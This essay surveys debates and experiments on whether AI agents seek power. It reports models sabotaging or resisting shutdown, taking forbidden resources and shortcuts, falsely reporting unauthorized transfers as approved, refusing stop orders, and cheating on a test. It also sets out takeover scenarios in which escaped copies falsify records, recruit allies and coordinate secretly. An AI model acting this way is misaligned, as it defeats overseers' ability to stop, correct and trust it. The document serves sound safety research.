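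In the simplest version of the model, each region is a row of bits, and the agent prefers orderly ones. Destroying an orderly bit frees enough energy to restore a spent bit elsewhere. Suppose the agent values an orderly bit at 1 where people live and at 3 everywhere else. Each time it destroys one of the people's bits to restore one elsewhere, it loses 1 and gains 3, so it continues as long as there are spent bits to restore. An agent may therefore care somewhat about people and still take everything they have.

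Thorstad objects that the model takes the values of 1 and 3 as given. Designers would presumably make the region where people live count for more, and resources would then flow towards people. Benson-Tilsen and Soares point out that even this agent wouldn't leave people alone, because it would fill their region with orderly bits, which isn't what people want. They are right about an agent that understands human welfare only as a row of bits, but the model gives no reason to expect real AI systems to have such a crude understanding.

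### Three claims about power

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who fear an AI takeover run together three different claims:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
3. A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

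Even if power would help an agent achieve its goals, that doesn't imply the agent will seek it. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. To conclude that an agent will seek power, we also need the premise that it has no other values strong enough to stop it.

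We also need a premise about the downsides of pursuing power, because it may not be worth the trouble. Carlsmith accepts that for most people it isn't. Some people reply that the downsides would be much smaller for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers in *Instrumental Divergence* that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so we can't know that the downsides are small without knowing what the agent wants. This answer is only partly convincing, because an agent that is better at making money needs less time and fails less often, which reduces the downsides for most goals that take time to achieve.

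The second claim doesn't imply the third either. Most people want a salary, few would rob a bank, and almost nobody tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because most people wouldn't enjoy ruling the world. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power but don't try to destroy every rival, perhaps because they value the welfare of foreigners at least somewhat. To get from the second claim to the third, we also have to assume that the agent cares so little about people, compared with what it could do with more power, that it would accept them permanently losing control.

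Carlsmith gets this premise by assuming that developers will deploy AI systems with the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that goals can be only slightly wrong. A system that cared a little too much about whether people drink green tea would be misaligned, but it wouldn't take over the world for that reason. He grants that training often produces wrong goals, but the examples he knows of mostly involve very simple systems, such as one that learned to collect keys and ignore the chests they open.

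He also asked GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research and gave sensible moral reasons. But an agent may still carry out a plan it knows is wrong, as Qwen 3.8's invoices suggest.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorem

Thorstad first objects that Turner and colleagues proved something other than the third claim. An agent that avoids shutdown may not want to disempower anybody. In the theorem, power just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent might want that in order to help humanity or save the whales. Turner and colleagues suggest that an agent that keeps its options open would gather resources, but they don't argue for this at length. Disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options, since it would leave fewer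 agents to interact with.

His second objection is that a simple change to the environment reverses the result. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things like counting sheep. In the robot example, suppose Dreamland has nine states, in which the robot counts one to nine sheep. The robot can now settle in 12 places, nine of them in Dreamland. If we shuffle 12 different rewards among these places, entering Dreamland is best in nine cases out of 12. Counting the same way as before, we now get a three-to-one majority for leaving the world alone instead of for staying on.

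Turner and colleagues could accept this result, but it would imply that developers could make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. Or they could say that no sensible agent would care how many sheep it counted. Thorstad finds this reply plausible, but if nine kinds of sheep-counting should count as one outcome, we need to know which differences the agent cares about before we can count outcomes at all. A defender could say that people will give AI systems goals about the outside world, which offers far more relevant variety than Dreamland. That is probably true, but it is an assumption about which goals the systems will have, and the theorem was meant to hold without such an assumption.

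His third objection is that we learn little about an agent by shuffling its values. Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he was lucky not to become a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to his options increases the share of shuffles in which he prefers a crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, an AI system that accepts shutdown may do so because it was trained to, however many other values it might have had.

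This is the strongest of the three objections because it applies to every result based on counting goals. But it has a limit when applied to AI systems. Thorstad is confident about his own values because we know a lot about how people grow up and usually turn out. We know much less about how training shapes an AI system's values, and the system may face choices unlike any in its training.

### Different goals, different means

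Gallow doubts that a superintelligent agent would seek power, even assuming, for the sake of argument, that its desires are a random draw from all possible desires. If the agent, whom he calls Sia, wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, gathering resources or improving her own mind would delay her.

Gallow proves a general version of this point. For any two actions with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. So different goals can call for different means in any decision. But as he acknowledges, this alone doesn't refute the thesis of instrumental convergence. One of the actions may still be much more probable than the other.

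To deal with this, he looks for choices that Sia would make more often than chance, meaning with a probability above 1/n when she has n options. He finds that Sia tends to prefer choices that leave less to luck, choices that preserve her present desires, and choices that give her more options later. But he finds no general tendency to seek survival, resources, better technology or a better mind. He concludes that the three tendencies at best weakly support the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe.

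Philosophers also disagree about individual items on Bostrom's list. *Artificial Intelligence* by Bales and colleagues mentions an argument by Salib that an AI system might avoid improving itself because it couldn't be sure of controlling its successor's goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, disputes Gallow's second tendency, arguing that rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* questions what it means for power to "promote" a goal and argues that the leading accounts don't support the dangerous version of the thesis.

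Gallow's third tendency is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, so the two sides disagree more about what to call the result than about the mathematics. Having more choices later often requires surviving, and sometimes requires resources. Bales and colleagues point out that Gallow's results, like the theorem, depend on sampling desires at random, whereas the important question is whether power would serve the goals that future systems actually have. Random desires are a poor guide to real AI systems, whether the result is alarming or reassuring.

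### When almost every goal favours power

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) takes a middle position. He also gives agents random goals, but his only assumptions about how they arise are that no outcome has a special status, every pattern of preferences is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent to everything. He measures power by the set of probabilities that an agent can bring about. For example, an agent that can only flip a fair coin has less power than one that can either flip the coin or choose which side lands face up.

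If one position offers everything another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose the first. Survival roughly fits this description, since a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were dead. If the first position lets the agent improve on the second in every direction, as a large sum of money might, almost every agent will choose it. Tarsney admits that such clear cases are rare, because real choices nearly always close off some possibilities.

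He then proves that no measure of power can both rank all positions and predict which positions random agents will tend to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any outcome it likes, and the other three then have a chance of 1/3 each. In the other position, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest prefers the first position, because there it is certain to be satisfied, while in the second its chance is only 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a chance of 1/2 rather than 1/3. Which position is more powerful therefore depends on how easily the agent is satisfied.

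Absolute power is an exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome for certain could always get its favourite. No other position could be better for it, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. But whether the agent should try to take over also depends on what it expects if it doesn't try. Suppose it values its favourite outcome at 1 and a failed takeover at 0. If it expects 0.9 without a takeover attempt, it should make one only if its chance of success is above 90%, but if it expects only 0.2, a chance just over 20% is enough.

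Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is most informative about AI systems that have a good chance of gaining overwhelming power. It is much less informative about a world with many strong agents, where even the most powerful can't hope to control everything and trying to is risky. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. If friends ordering pizza would each go along with anything the others suggested, each has absolute power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way.

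### One agent may be enough

People who worry about power-seeking can grant many of these objections. The theorems were about tendencies, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers try to choose good rewards rather than picking them at random. But they add that rewards that don't favour seeking power may still be hard to find.

Tarsney also observes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power would be alarming. Showing that many goals don't favour power is therefore not enough to establish safety. Carlsmith's argument needs only some deployed systems to seek power in harmful ways, whereas Thorstad's third claim is about a wide range of agents. One very capable agent with an ambitious goal and few scruples could be enough to cause harm, if nobody could stop it.

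This is a good reply, but it changes what has to be shown. A theorem that most goals lead to seeking power would give us reason to expect danger by default. If only some goals do, we need evidence that training will produce one of them and that the system will be capable enough to act on it.

Ngo and colleagues describe how training might produce an agent that seeks power. Suppose an agent has learned a large-scale goal that its developers wouldn't want, and understands that they would penalize bad behaviour. It behaves well and earns high rewards, which strengthen whatever produced the good behaviour, including the unwanted goal. Once the agent recognizes that training is over, it seeks power more directly. This account doesn't assume that the agent's goals are random. But an agent that sincerely wanted to do its task would earn the same rewards, so the account better explains how training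 could fail to remove a bad goal than where the goal would come from.

### What a theorem would have to assume

To predict whether a trained agent will resist shutdown, we would need something like this:

P(resists) = sum over goals of P(goal | training) × P(resists | goal, situation)

The theorems mostly concern the last factor, whether a given goal favours resistance. Because they give every shuffled goal the same weight, they are little help in estimating the first factor, how likely training is to produce each goal.

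The robot example shows how much that factor matters. Suppose training makes each of the six reward distributions that favour switching off w times as likely as each of the other 18. The chance that the robot accepts shutdown is then

6w / (6w + 18) = w / (w + 3)

If w is 1, the chance is 25%, as in the theorem. For a chance of 99%, w must be 297, or 99 million if there are a million rooms instead of three. Training often produces results that would be much less likely to arise by chance. The chance of typing a particular ten-letter word by hitting letters at random is about one in 141 trillion, yet language models spell such words without difficulty. The number of goals that favour resistance is therefore not a serious obstacle if training selects against them.

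It is harder to tell whether that push extends to situations that weren't in training. Krakovna and Kramar in effect assume that w is 1 there, because nothing the agent learned applies to the new states. Thorstad assumes that the lessons carry over. To settle the matter, a theorem would need a definite assumption between these two, specifying how much an agent's acceptance of shutdown in ordinary tests raises the chance that it accepts shutdown when it could get away with refusing.

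The theorem would also need assumptions about how patient the agent becomes through training, how much it comes to care about people compared with its other goals, and what it could expect to gain by cooperating. It would also have to address the possibility, which Ngo and colleagues describe, that an agent only pretends to be willing to be switched off. That agent would get the same rewards in training as one that is actually willing, so the theorem would need a reason to think that training is more likely to produce the willing agent.

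## Do present AI agents seek power?

Researchers have begun to test directly whether current AI agents seek power, that is, try to gain or keep resources, access or freedom of action beyond what their task allows or needs. The tests are meant to measure propensity, or what an agent tends to choose, rather than what it can do.

It is hard to tell why an AI agent acts as it does just by watching it. If it leaves its off switch alone, it may accept being shut down, or it may not know how to disable the switch. If it disables the switch, it may be playing a role learned from the many human stories about machines that resist being shut down. It may also suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want, or it may have received two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one.

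In experiments at the University of California, AI models sometimes acted to keep other models from being shut down. This behaviour has more than one possible explanation. According to Fortune (2026), the researchers suggest that the models may have picked up a human pattern of protecting others, but they also raise the possibility of "something resembling AI solidarity".

### The shutdown experiments

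In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 frequently sabotaged the shutdown, sometimes even when told to allow it. This looks like self-preservation, but shutting down would also have stopped o3 from finishing the maths the user had asked for.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs of each version. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model asked for the next problem immediately. Without advance warning, it complied 7% of the time, and in many of the other runs it tried to hand in or save its answers first. When the instructions warned that a shutdown might come and that the model must allow it, compliance rose to 84%. When they added that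 this took priority over everything else, compliance rose to 100%, and it stayed there when the researchers also told the model that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer one. The clearer instructions worked equally well on o3 and o4-mini.

The model also seems to have suspected that the shutdown message was a puzzle. In 89% of the runs where it received the warning but didn't comply, it considered whether the message was part of the real challenge.

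In Palisade's *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it, although Google DeepMind found that Palisade's wording was also less effective than its own in the Gemini experiment. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* extends Palisade's work to thirteen models and more than 100,000 trials. The models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions. The wording and placement of an instruction can therefore matter a great deal, and developers can't assume that they will get both right.

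One reader of the Google DeepMind post argued that avoiding shutdown to finish some maths is the reasoning that the instrumental convergence thesis predicts, and that a firm instruction merely outweighs it. One of the researchers replied that he thought narrow reasoning about the task at hand was enough to explain the results, without a general tendency to avoid shutdown that training might instil. A further experiment supports his view, since all three models complied every time when the shutdown order came after they had handed in their answers.

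That is reassuring only about agents with short tasks, since the narrow reason to avoid shutdown lasts as long as the task does.

### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, criticizes this kind of research more broadly. It compares claims that AI systems already "scheme", or covertly pursue goals their developers don't want, to the attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water bird", she seemed to have made up a new expression. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. One of Nim's longest "sentences" was a 16-sign request for an orange.

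Summerfield and colleagues think that research on scheming also relies too much on anecdotes. In a famous one, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and claimed to be blind. Retellings often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing.

Summerfield and colleagues also find that many studies lack a proper comparison. A study of cheating at chess counted some unexpected moves as attempts to hack the game, though the model may have just played badly. They do accept the finding that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its games. Other studies give a model two conflicting goals and report that it sometimes pursues the alarming one. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, might waver in the same way without worrying anyone. Finally, they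 object to the language used to describe models. One paper uses the word "pretend" and its variants 137 times about a model that, in their view, may have no single identity to hide.

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the reply that a single example is enough when the worst case is a catastrophe. They answer that a tennis player who wrongly calls one ball out may be cheating or may have made a mistake, and that we can only know which from a repeated pattern. Estimating a propensity does require repeated observations, but a single well-documented case can still show that a safeguard doesn't work. Another reply is that AI is improving too fast for researchers to run every control before they publish. Summerfield and colleagues partly accept this, and say that the comparison with apes doesn't hold here.

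A third reply is that a model can scheme *because* it is following instructions. Its proponents consider this much less worrying, since people can tell an obedient model what to do. But an obedient agent is only as safe as the person giving the orders, and people often tell agents what to achieve without saying how, as in the shutdown experiments.

### Seven tasks with a shortcut

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) avoids many of these faults. It gives agents seven office-like computer tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In three tasks, the shortcut provides resources: money from a restricted reserve to make an audit balance, another team's credits to cover a budget shortfall, or a more privileged account to get a job through before a deadline. In another three, the shortcut interferes with controls that would pause a software rollout,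 stop an expensive training run or retire the machine the agent is using. In the last, the agent can leave hidden notes for its future sessions.

The prompt describes the task but not the shortcut. The agent has to discover the shortcut among policy documents, logs and tools, as an employee might. A program then checks the state of the computer to see whether the agent took the shortcut, so the score doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the agent's reasoning.

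Each task comes in eight versions. Ten models attempted each version of each task three times, for 1,680 runs in all. They took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%), including two that the researchers added to the count after reading the records. The table shows the distribution of these cases. Several of its counts are calculated from the differences that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report.

| Version | Shortcuts in 210 runs |
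|---|---|
| Baseline: rules forbid the shortcut, official route is open | 4 |
| As baseline, but someone is monitoring the agent | 6 |
| As baseline, but the rules are vague | 14 |
| As baseline, but success is critical | 4 |
| Success is critical, with "existential" stakes | 3 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, and it helps | 17 |
| Rules permit the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 |
| Rules forbid the shortcut, official route is blocked | 37 |

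Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, far more than any other change. Telling the agent how much was at stake made almost no difference. The overall figure of 5.1% therefore depends heavily on the mix of versions. In the four versions where the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the agent could succeed without it, agents took it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%.

The cases were also concentrated in a few models and tasks. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each took the shortcut in about 17% of runs, and together accounted for 57 of the 86 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it, but each had only 168 runs, so their true rates could be as high as about 2%. Three of the seven tasks (the budget shortfall, the software rollout and the machine due for retirement) accounted for 73 of the cases.

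In the budget task, GLM-5.1 was still 500 credits short after making the safe savings. It took only the 500 it needed from another team and noted that the finance department would sort out the transfer later. An agent that wanted resources for their own sake, or for future projects, would have had a reason to take more. GPT-5.5, in the same position, reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

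The other records mostly fit this picture of agents determined to finish a job. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues judged that 83 of the 86 cases were real shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of them, the agent had tried the official route first. But in 69, it had already opened the policy or another document that set the limits, so ignorance of the rules can't explain most of the cases. Some agents also gave false reports afterwards. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, described an unauthorized transfer as "finance-approved". False reports are worrying whatever the motive, although the researchers caution that they don't prove deliberate deception.

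In a small follow-up where the official route was blocked, the two Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18.

Agents also break rules when doing so brings them no power. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test by the security company Irregular in which GLM-5.3 had to find flaws in software. GLM-5.3 was told not to reproduce code from memory, but it did so repeatedly and used the code to reach the right answers. Similarly, an agent that gets out of its test environment isn't necessarily seeking power. When o1 did so, it was still trying to complete its task. If an agent left to keep running somewhere else after its task was over, that would be much better evidence of power-seeking.

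### Agents as system administrators

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) looked for agents that take more than they need. They put seven models in charge of a Linux computer and gave them ordinary maintenance jobs. An agent asked to create an account for an auditor, for instance, would be seeking power if it also quietly gave itself unrestricted access. Each run consisted of ten tasks in one continuous session, so an agent could in principle prepare for later tasks. Each model did ten runs in each of four conditions, so the seven models attempted 2,800 tasks in total.

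A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the records and flagged 51 tasks. Human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. The corrected rates ranged from 0% for Grok 4 Fast to 5.56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no other model was above 1.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore accounts for about 22 of the 40 cases. Azarm and colleagues suspect that many of its cases were due to confusion, because the model often started the next task in the list without being asked and guessed what it involved.

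To check that the judge could recognize power-seeking, the researchers explicitly told Gemini 2.5 Pro to acquire privileges, expand its role and persist when told to stop. The judge flagged all 40 of these runs. This shows that it can detect blatant power-seeking by one model following orders, but it is weaker evidence that the judge would notice an agent trying to be discreet. Human reviewers also checked only a sample of the 2,749 tasks that the judge passed, and the corrected rates assume that it was right about all the others.

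In two of the conditions, the researchers threatened to terminate agents that passed too few tests. The threat alone didn't increase power-seeking, as the judge flagged 1% of tasks with it and 2% without it. Difficulty seems to have mattered more. The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took the agent 16 to 20 turns, but only 1% of those that took five or fewer. Like the blocked route in *Instrumental Choices*, this suggests that agents overstep mainly when a task is going badly. It also makes Grok 4 Fast's perfect record less impressive, since that model usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns.

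These rates exclude the most striking result. During the runs, the researchers sent the agent a security alert ordering it to abandon its task, along with a code that its original instructions had mentioned. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 rejected 60 to 70% of the alerts. Azarm and colleagues scored this separately as resistance to goal modification, even though their definition of power-seeking includes resisting termination. Counting these refusals as power-seeking would have made some of the rates far higher.

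This example could arguably be left out. Opus 4.6 argued that the alert came as a message from a user, not from the system, and that somebody could have copied the code. The alert was genuine, but the researchers had no way to send Claude models a system message partway through a conversation. People want agents to ignore strangers who tell them to stop working, and an agent that can't tell its operator from a stranger will sometimes ignore its operator too. Even an innocent mistake of this kind is a problem for an operator who urgently needs to stop the agent.

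The 5.1% from *Instrumental Choices* and the 0 to 5.6% from *SysAdmin* measure different things, so together they don't show that present agents seek power about one time in twenty or less. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues planted a shortcut in every task and, in one version out of eight, made it the only way to succeed. Azarm and colleagues counted only actions that went beyond what the task needed, so they might not have counted GLM-5.1's transfer of exactly 500 credits. The two teams also tested different models. Neither percentage estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where most tasks contain no such shortcut but some agents work for much longer.

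### Does reinforcement learning make it worse?

If training on rewards teaches agents to value whatever helps them succeed, power-seeking should increase as training continues. In October 2026, *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model whose developers released copies saved at many stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from comparisons between better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code.

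Alparslan and colleagues gave the model the same 76 written scenarios at 16 stages of training, about things like evading shutdown, making copies of itself or hiding unwanted behaviour. GPT-4o judged whether each answer showed this kind of reasoning. The share that did rose from 25.0% after training on example answers to 38.2% after training on comparisons and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, then fell to 11.8% in the finished model. For a larger model from the same family, the share fell from 35.5% after training on example answers to 22.4% in the finished model, but the researchers didn't test the stages in between.

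More than half of the initial rise therefore came before reinforcement learning began, and reinforcement learning as a whole brought the rate down. This is evidence against the claim that rewards always push a model towards power. But each scenario counts for 1.3 percentage points, so the smaller changes may be noise. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers at the peak, compared with 88% for the finished model. The limit on answer length may also have affected the results, because the judge may have seen fewer finished plans if the model learned to reason at greater length.

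The scenarios are also open to the objections in *Lessons from a Chimp*. In one, the model is organizing a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and the prompt asks whether it would consider subtle approaches, including steps that people might not notice. An answer to such a leading question is weak evidence of what an agent would do with real tools. Money or survival would do little to help a model earn rewards for solving maths problems. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such narrow rewards may be why the rate fell. Training on long tasks, in which extra resources would help, could have a different effect.

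A better method would identify which parts of training make a trait more common. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring these effects, which could reduce the guesswork about why a trait becomes more or less common.

### Reasoning about training

Current models sometimes think about how training will change them. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports examples found in records of routine tests at Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for scheming. GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned that training might reinforce any misbehaviour and make it more likely later. When deciding what to do, it sometimes took into account what kind of agent it wanted to be in future. The tests didn't mention training or future models, and nobody had tried to provoke such reasoning.

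This matters because Bostrom lists protecting one's present goals as an instrumental goal, and Ngo and colleagues include it in their account of how an unwanted goal could survive training. In the examples from GLM-5.3, the model appeared to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to protect bad goals.

So far this is evidence of an ability and an occasional habit of thought, not of a plan to gain power. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reward-seeking and "metagaming", in which a model tries to work out how somebody will score it. OpenAI has reported that one of its models metagamed so much that researchers found it hard to tell whether the model thought it was in training. A model can also recognize a test but misjudge its purpose. In OpenAI's example, a safety test checks whether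 the model refuses dangerous instructions, but the model may conclude that it will earn a reward by following them.

### Telling a goal from a habit

*Instrumental Choices* rules out the explanation that the agents took whatever was available, as GPT-OSS-20B did with its useless keys. When the rules permitted the shortcut, agents took it 17 times if it was useful and only once if it wasn't. But an agent that cares only about its present task would show the same pattern as one that wants power more generally, because the shortcut had no use beyond the task.

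Researchers could separate these possibilities by varying what the resources can be used for. Suppose an agent works through a series of tasks in one session, as in *SysAdmin*, and at some point could break the rules by taking extra computing credits. The table shows what three kinds of agent would tend to do if they thought they could get away with it.

| The credits are... | Wants only to finish the present task | Wants resources for later | Has a habit of taking credits |
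|---|---|---|---|
| Useful now | Takes them | Takes them | Takes them |
| Useful only in later tasks | Leaves them | Takes them | Takes them |
| About to expire unused | Leaves them | Leaves them | Takes them |
| Useful only later, and in an unfamiliar form | Leaves them | Takes them | Leaves them |

The last row matters because an agent acting out of habit would need to recognize a familiar opportunity, whereas an agent with a goal should also spot an unfamiliar one. Researchers could then repeat the experiment with unrelated tasks, including some that the agent can complete only by letting itself be shut down. It would be evidence of a general drive if the agent sought resources and survival across all of them, but the narrow explanation would be enough if it accepted shutdown whenever a task required it.

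The instructions would have to state clearly which rule takes priority, and the agent would need an approved way to report that it was stuck. Researchers would also have to check separately that the agent knew how to take the credits, so that they didn't mistake inability for restraint. They would need many more runs than *Instrumental Choices*, which had 210 of each version, spread over ten models. If agents take forbidden credits 2% of the time in one condition and 4% in another, researchers need about 1,100 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

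Even this design could miss an agent that wanted resources for later but suspected a test. Such an agent could leave the credits alone unless they helped with its task, and so behave exactly like one that wanted only to finish. Højmark and Newman argue that researchers should study such propensities throughout training, not only in the finished model. An agent that had learned to hide its aims might have pursued them more openly earlier in training.

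## Which abilities would let AI systems gain power?

Even if some AI systems want power, they would have to be able to take it from people who resist. GLM-5.1 could take 500 credits from another team's budget, but taking control of a country would be far harder. Writers who think AI systems could take power from people disagree about which abilities this would require.

### One system far ahead of everyone

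Bostrom and Yudkowsky emphasize the case of a single system far more capable than humans. Bostrom describes several "cognitive superpowers" such a system might have. It could improve itself by doing its own AI research. It could also hack into computers around the world, manipulate people, make large amounts of money, and develop powerful weapons that are quick and cheap to build. Because it would plan better than any person, it would avoid any takeover attempt that people could detect and stop.

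These abilities support one another. A system that was brilliant at hacking but poor at strategy might steal $10 million and get caught within a week. A better strategist might earn the money legally, persuade a contractor to rent a laboratory, and hide its plans until it had a weapon that no army could counter.

Grace doubts that individual intelligence brings this much power. She compares Alice, a genius in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average American today. Alice may struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because millions of people shared their discoveries and learned to coordinate. A system somewhat cleverer than a person would add very little to that stock of knowledge by itself. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, still took about 100,000 people several years, even with the famously brilliant John von Neumann among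 its recruits.

Grace adds that clever people don't rule everyone else. People with an IQ of 130 earn more than average, by very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year. This is weak evidence about a system far cleverer than any human, because the differences between people are small by comparison. The example of the Manhattan Project is a better argument, because it shows how much work a single system would have to do to get ahead of a whole society.

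Some tasks may also have limits that no amount of intelligence can overcome. Grace's examples include noughts and crosses, which good players already play perfectly, and the weather, which AI probably can't predict much further ahead than people can. If human behaviour is as chaotic as the weather, a plan that depends on manipulating hundreds of people in turn will probably fail.

### Hundreds of millions of copies

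Karnofsky argues that AI could defeat humanity without being much more intelligent than people, because there could be so many copies of it. He supposes that around 2036 a developer trains a system that can do anything a person can do while working remotely from a computer. Using estimates from an earlier report by Cotra, he assumes that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations per second. The computing power that trained the system could then run it for

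10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

Karnofsky estimates that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI system could then run roughly 300 million copies of it for a year each. That is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, more than 100 times the US armed forces, and about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so Karnofsky thinks their number could reach billions.

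The total depends heavily on how much computing power each copy needs. Karnofsky assumes a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and using her figure would reduce the total to about 30 million copies. The total also falls if the first human-level system takes less computation to train. If training took only 10²⁷ calculations, the same amount of computation would run about 300,000 copies for a year on Karnofsky's assumption, which is the workforce of a large company. So the argument is weaker if human-level AI arrives early and takes little computation to train, although a developer could also run copies on the computers that serve its customers.

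One reader asked what would happen if the developer had spent nearly all its budget on training. Karnofsky replied that people who had put that much money into a speculative project would probably come up with the same amount again once it had worked.

People could still switch off the computers, so Karnofsky thinks the copies would need a safe base. They might get one by recruiting human allies to rent property and servers for them, or by falsifying a company's records so that they seemed to be working for the company while working for themselves. He doesn't think running only a few copies would be safe either, because large amounts of computing power would then be available for other uses, and a single escaped system could rent or steal enough of it to multiply.

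*AGI safety from first principles* distinguishes between one system that seizes control through technological breakthroughs and several that gradually gain influence until they are more powerful than people and any AI systems still on people's side. Ngo thinks the outcome depends partly on how fast AI develops. If one developer's system improves tenfold in a month, its rivals have no time to respond. If the same improvement takes five years, other developers will have similar systems, and AI is more likely to gain influence by winning contracts, managing investments and giving advice. He thinks the outcome also depends on how well people understand the systems, how tightly people restrict their use, and whether companies and governments cooperate.

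Grace points out that AI systems mostly don't get paid, which makes it hard for them to gain power through ordinary competition. If an agent does excellent work for a bank, the bank's owners keep the profit. To gain power this way, AI systems would need people to let them own things, or would have to divert resources without their owners noticing.

### Would the copies work together?

Three hundred million copies of an AI system would be much less dangerous if they disagreed with one another. To carry out a plan against people, the copies would need to keep it secret as well as act together, because any copy could warn people. If each copy had a one-in-a-million chance of reporting the plan, a plan involving 1,000 copies would stay secret 99.9% of the time, but one involving all 300 million would lead to about 300 reports on average.

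But this assumes that each copy decides independently, and copies of the same model might not. If one copy decided to keep quiet, the others might well do the same, and each could guess this without communicating. Karnofsky also thinks there is a reasonable chance that AI systems would share many goals because developers build them in similar ways.

Having the same kind of goal isn't always enough to make copies of a model cooperate. Copies that all want a certain set of theorems proved can share the work, but copies that each want the largest possible budget for themselves are rivals. Different instructions and records could also lead copies to pursue different projects. Developers could make cooperation harder by limiting the messages that copies can exchange, using another developer's model to monitor them, and rewarding any copy that reports a plot.

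Cooperation also takes skill. Paliskara and colleagues found that most agents in large teams were idle, and Srinivasan and colleagues found that teams neglected problems that a single agent would have fixed. Putting one agent in charge of safety helped, so some of these failures may be easy to correct.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a reason to think that large teams of AI agents could do very long projects. Longer jobs are easier for people to divide. Several people can't usefully share a one-hour job like fixing a single bug, because each step depends on the last, but they can divide a month's work, and they almost always divide work that would take one person years. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a much larger project and hand out pieces of it to the rest. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because workers benefit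 from understanding the whole project, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months. But AI agents are cheap to run and patient, so they could keep far more detailed records than human teams do.

### Why haven't companies taken over?

Grace observes that the usual argument for expecting an AI takeover seems to apply equally well to companies. Companies pursue goals that differ from what is good for humanity, and a large company is far more capable than any individual. If that were enough for a takeover, companies should already control the future. They do seek power and cause real problems, but people have generally kept those problems under control.

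She expects some people to reply that companies are made of humans who can restrain them, and others that companies aren't intelligent or coherent enough. She responds that the argument about AI then needs to mention these limits and explain why they wouldn't apply to AI.

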